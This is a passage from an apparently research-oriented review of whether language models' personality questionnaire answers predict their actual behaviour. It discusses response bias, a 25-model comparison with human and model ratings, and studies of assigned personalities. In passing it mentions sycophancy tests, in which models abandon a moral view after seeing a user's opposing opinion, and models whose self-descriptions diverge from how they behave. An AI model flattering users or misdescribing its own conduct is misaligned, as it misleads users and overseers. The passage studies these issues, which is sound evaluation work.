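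An instruction such as "extremely talkative" has no exact value on a five-point scale, so the absolute slope means little. Comparing the slopes of the corrected and uncorrected scores is safer. The profiles should include unattractive ones, since a model that favors flattering answers can match a diligent profile by accident.

A model can also pass this test too easily. One of the Big Five items printed by Serapio-García and colleagues is about being talkative, and a model told to be talkative could answer it by matching the word. A harder test would describe the character through events, such as a dinner where the character talked over everyone else. Even then, recovering the assigned trait shows only that the questionnaire can detect a trait the model is acting out, which is little evidence about the score the model gets when no character is assigned.

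### Contreras's comparison with behaviour

A score meant to describe what a model does should agree with what people see the model doing. Ye and colleagues call this kind of evidence predictive validity, and give the example of a test score that correlates with job performance.

Contreras collected such evidence in March and April 2026 for 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questionnaire had 240 statements to rate, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 scenarios with four options in random order. Contreras ran every item 30 times, then used factor analysis to select 100 of the statements for the five scales. Each scale had an alpha of at least 0.93.

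Contreras observed behaviour by sending every model 20 everyday requests, five times each, for a total of 2,500 replies. In one request the user asks when the Roman Empire fell, and in another the user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner. The 151 human raters rated 300 of the replies. Three language models rated all 2,500, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models.

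The table gives correlations across the 25 models. The "ceiling" is roughly the highest correlation that the noise in the human ratings allows.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | 95% interval | Ceiling | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
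| Guardedness (refuses, stays cautious) | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds what nobody asked for) | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.18 | | 0.51 |

The two sets of raters agreed reasonably well, so the models behaved differently in ways observers could see. The models' self-reports mostly did not match those differences. Guardedness is the clearest case because it had the most reliable human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average.

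Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation reached 71% of the ceiling, and when Contreras analysed each request separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20. But self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12), while people's ratings of verbosity correlated with it more strongly (0.44). The result depends heavily on a few models. GPT-5.4 Nano rated itself 3.7 standard deviations below average, and people also rated it low. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave correlations from 0.20 to 0.47.

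The choice of rater also mattered. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings and 0.18 with people's. The evidence for that gap is modest (p = 0.04, uncorrected for testing five scales), but a researcher who had used only model raters would have concluded that the scale worked.

Twenty-five models are too few to say much about any single scale. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The interval for the mean correlation is narrower and is evidence against a moderate average relationship, although several of the models come from the same developers and so aren't independent.

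### Were those scores free of response bias?

Contreras's result does not prove that a bias-corrected score can fail, because the final scales were not balanced, even though the original questionnaire was. Agreement with any of the 29 responsiveness items or 26 deference items lowers the score on that scale, while agreement with any item on the other three scales raises the score. A model that agreed strongly with everything would score 1 on responsiveness and deference and 5 on guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

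The responsiveness items include one about treating instructions as "a starting point rather than a fixed specification" and another about following instructions exactly as stated. Disagreeing with either raises a model's responsiveness score, even though the two conflict. Factor analysis probably put them in the same group, because differences in how readily models agree can group statements together regardless of their meaning. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest responsiveness score, 1.49, which means its average answer to the 29 responsiveness statements was 4.51.

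Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may inflate the alphas, and reports gaps of at most 0.22 points between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items within a scale. If those gaps are averages over models, they could hide larger biases in opposite directions among individual models.

Bias of this kind would lower the correlation with behaviour. If a share $w$ of the differences in scores comes from the trait, and the rest comes from a bias unrelated to behaviour, then

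$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{w} \times c ,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the trait and behaviour without bias or noise, and $c$ is the ceiling from the table. If bias made up half of the differences, even a perfect match would produce correlations of only 0.39 to 0.55, and at 85% they would be 0.21 to 0.30. In that last case, the observed mean of 0.09 could come from a true correlation of about 0.35. The 85% figure is only an illustration, since it comes from a different questionnaire and a group with many small models.

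A less prominent result in the same study is better evidence that corrected scores can fail. Contreras compared the rated statements with the scenarios written for the same 12 qualities. About half the statements for each quality were reverse-keyed, which should have cancelled most of the agreement bias, and shuffling should have cancelled position bias in the scenarios. Yet the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). Each quality had only five scenarios, so noise could account for some of this. Flattery could also have affected either format.

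Models probably do have stable habits, given the agreement between raters, and none of this is evidence against that. Balancing the final scales might have helped, but Contreras didn't test balanced versions against the behaviour ratings.

### Evidence from assigned personalities

Serapio-García and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They report that setting a model's personality in the prompt changes both its questionnaire scores and the text it writes later, such as social media posts. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in 2025. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) used an extended list of the same kind of adjectives in its prompts and gave models the IPIP-NEO-300 to check that the prompts had worked. It found that the prompts also affected capability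 and safety.

These results are compatible with Contreras's. A prompt that calls a model extremely anxious can make both its questionnaire answers and its posts anxious, so they agree because both follow the prompt. Contreras assigned no personality and compared the models as they normally respond. Agreement under an assigned personality makes the questionnaire a reasonable check that the prompt took effect, but a developer who wants to know how an unprompted model will behave needs evidence from models with no assigned personality.

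Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the personality scores with 11 other questionnaires on related subjects. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the posts, because the same model answered both questionnaires under the same prompt. A tendency to agree or to flatter could make two questionnaires correlate even if neither described the model's behaviour.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether assigned personalities carry over to choices. They gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire, a self-regulation questionnaire and tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In the sycophancy task, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. The honesty tasks compared the model's stated confidence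 with its accuracy and with its later confidence.

Assigning an agreeable personality greatly changed the self-reports. In a typical analysis, each standard deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the agreeable prompt by about 52. For sycophancy, the multiplier was 1.03, which is practically no relationship. One of three versions of the prompt may have had a small effect on sycophancy, with estimates ranging from slightly negative to clearly positive. A self-regulation prompt also changed the self-reports without reliably affecting risk-taking.

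Posts and card games are different kinds of behaviour, which may explain much of the disagreement between this study and Serapio-García and colleagues' work. An assigned personality could easily change a model's tone without changing its decisions. It's also debatable whether an agreeable character should give up its view on a moral dilemma.

### Default self-reports and choices

Han and colleagues also compared self-reports with behaviour when the models had not been given a special personality. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50%. The larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, 64% had the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance,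 and one such result among 12 models could be luck.

This supports Contreras less directly than it appears to. For each model, the analysis mostly used 27 runs with three general prompts and three temperatures, and it adjusted for differences between prompts and between temperatures. The remaining variation is largely random from run to run. A model could therefore describe its usual behaviour perfectly and still show no link between a slightly higher score in one run and a slightly riskier choice in another.

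The expected directions also came from research on people. Extraverted people tend to take more risks, but a model could accurately report that it is talkative and still play a card game cautiously. The questionnaire score would then be accurate, and the human pattern would not apply to the model.

### A fairer test of a correction

The clearest way to test whether a correction helps is to correlate both the corrected and the uncorrected scores with the same behaviour. A correction that raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.30 would be useful even if 0.30 is too low for judging an individual model. Neither Contreras nor Han and colleagues made this comparison.

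The behaviour measured should be close to what the items describe. For a scale about abandoning correct answers, that means counting how often the model abandons one, preferably with people checking a sample of the replies. But detecting a correlation of 0.20 across models with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 190 independent models, more than most researchers could find. Comparing many situations within each model, as Blandfort and Pawar did, avoids this problem but requires questions about particular situations.

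Researchers could start with existing data, since Contreras released the answers and the ratings. The original questionnaire had 20 statements about verbosity and 20 about refusing requests, with about half of each set reverse-keyed. Comparing scores on these balanced sets with people's ratings of verbosity and guardedness would show whether removing the agreement bias brings the self-reports any closer to behaviour.
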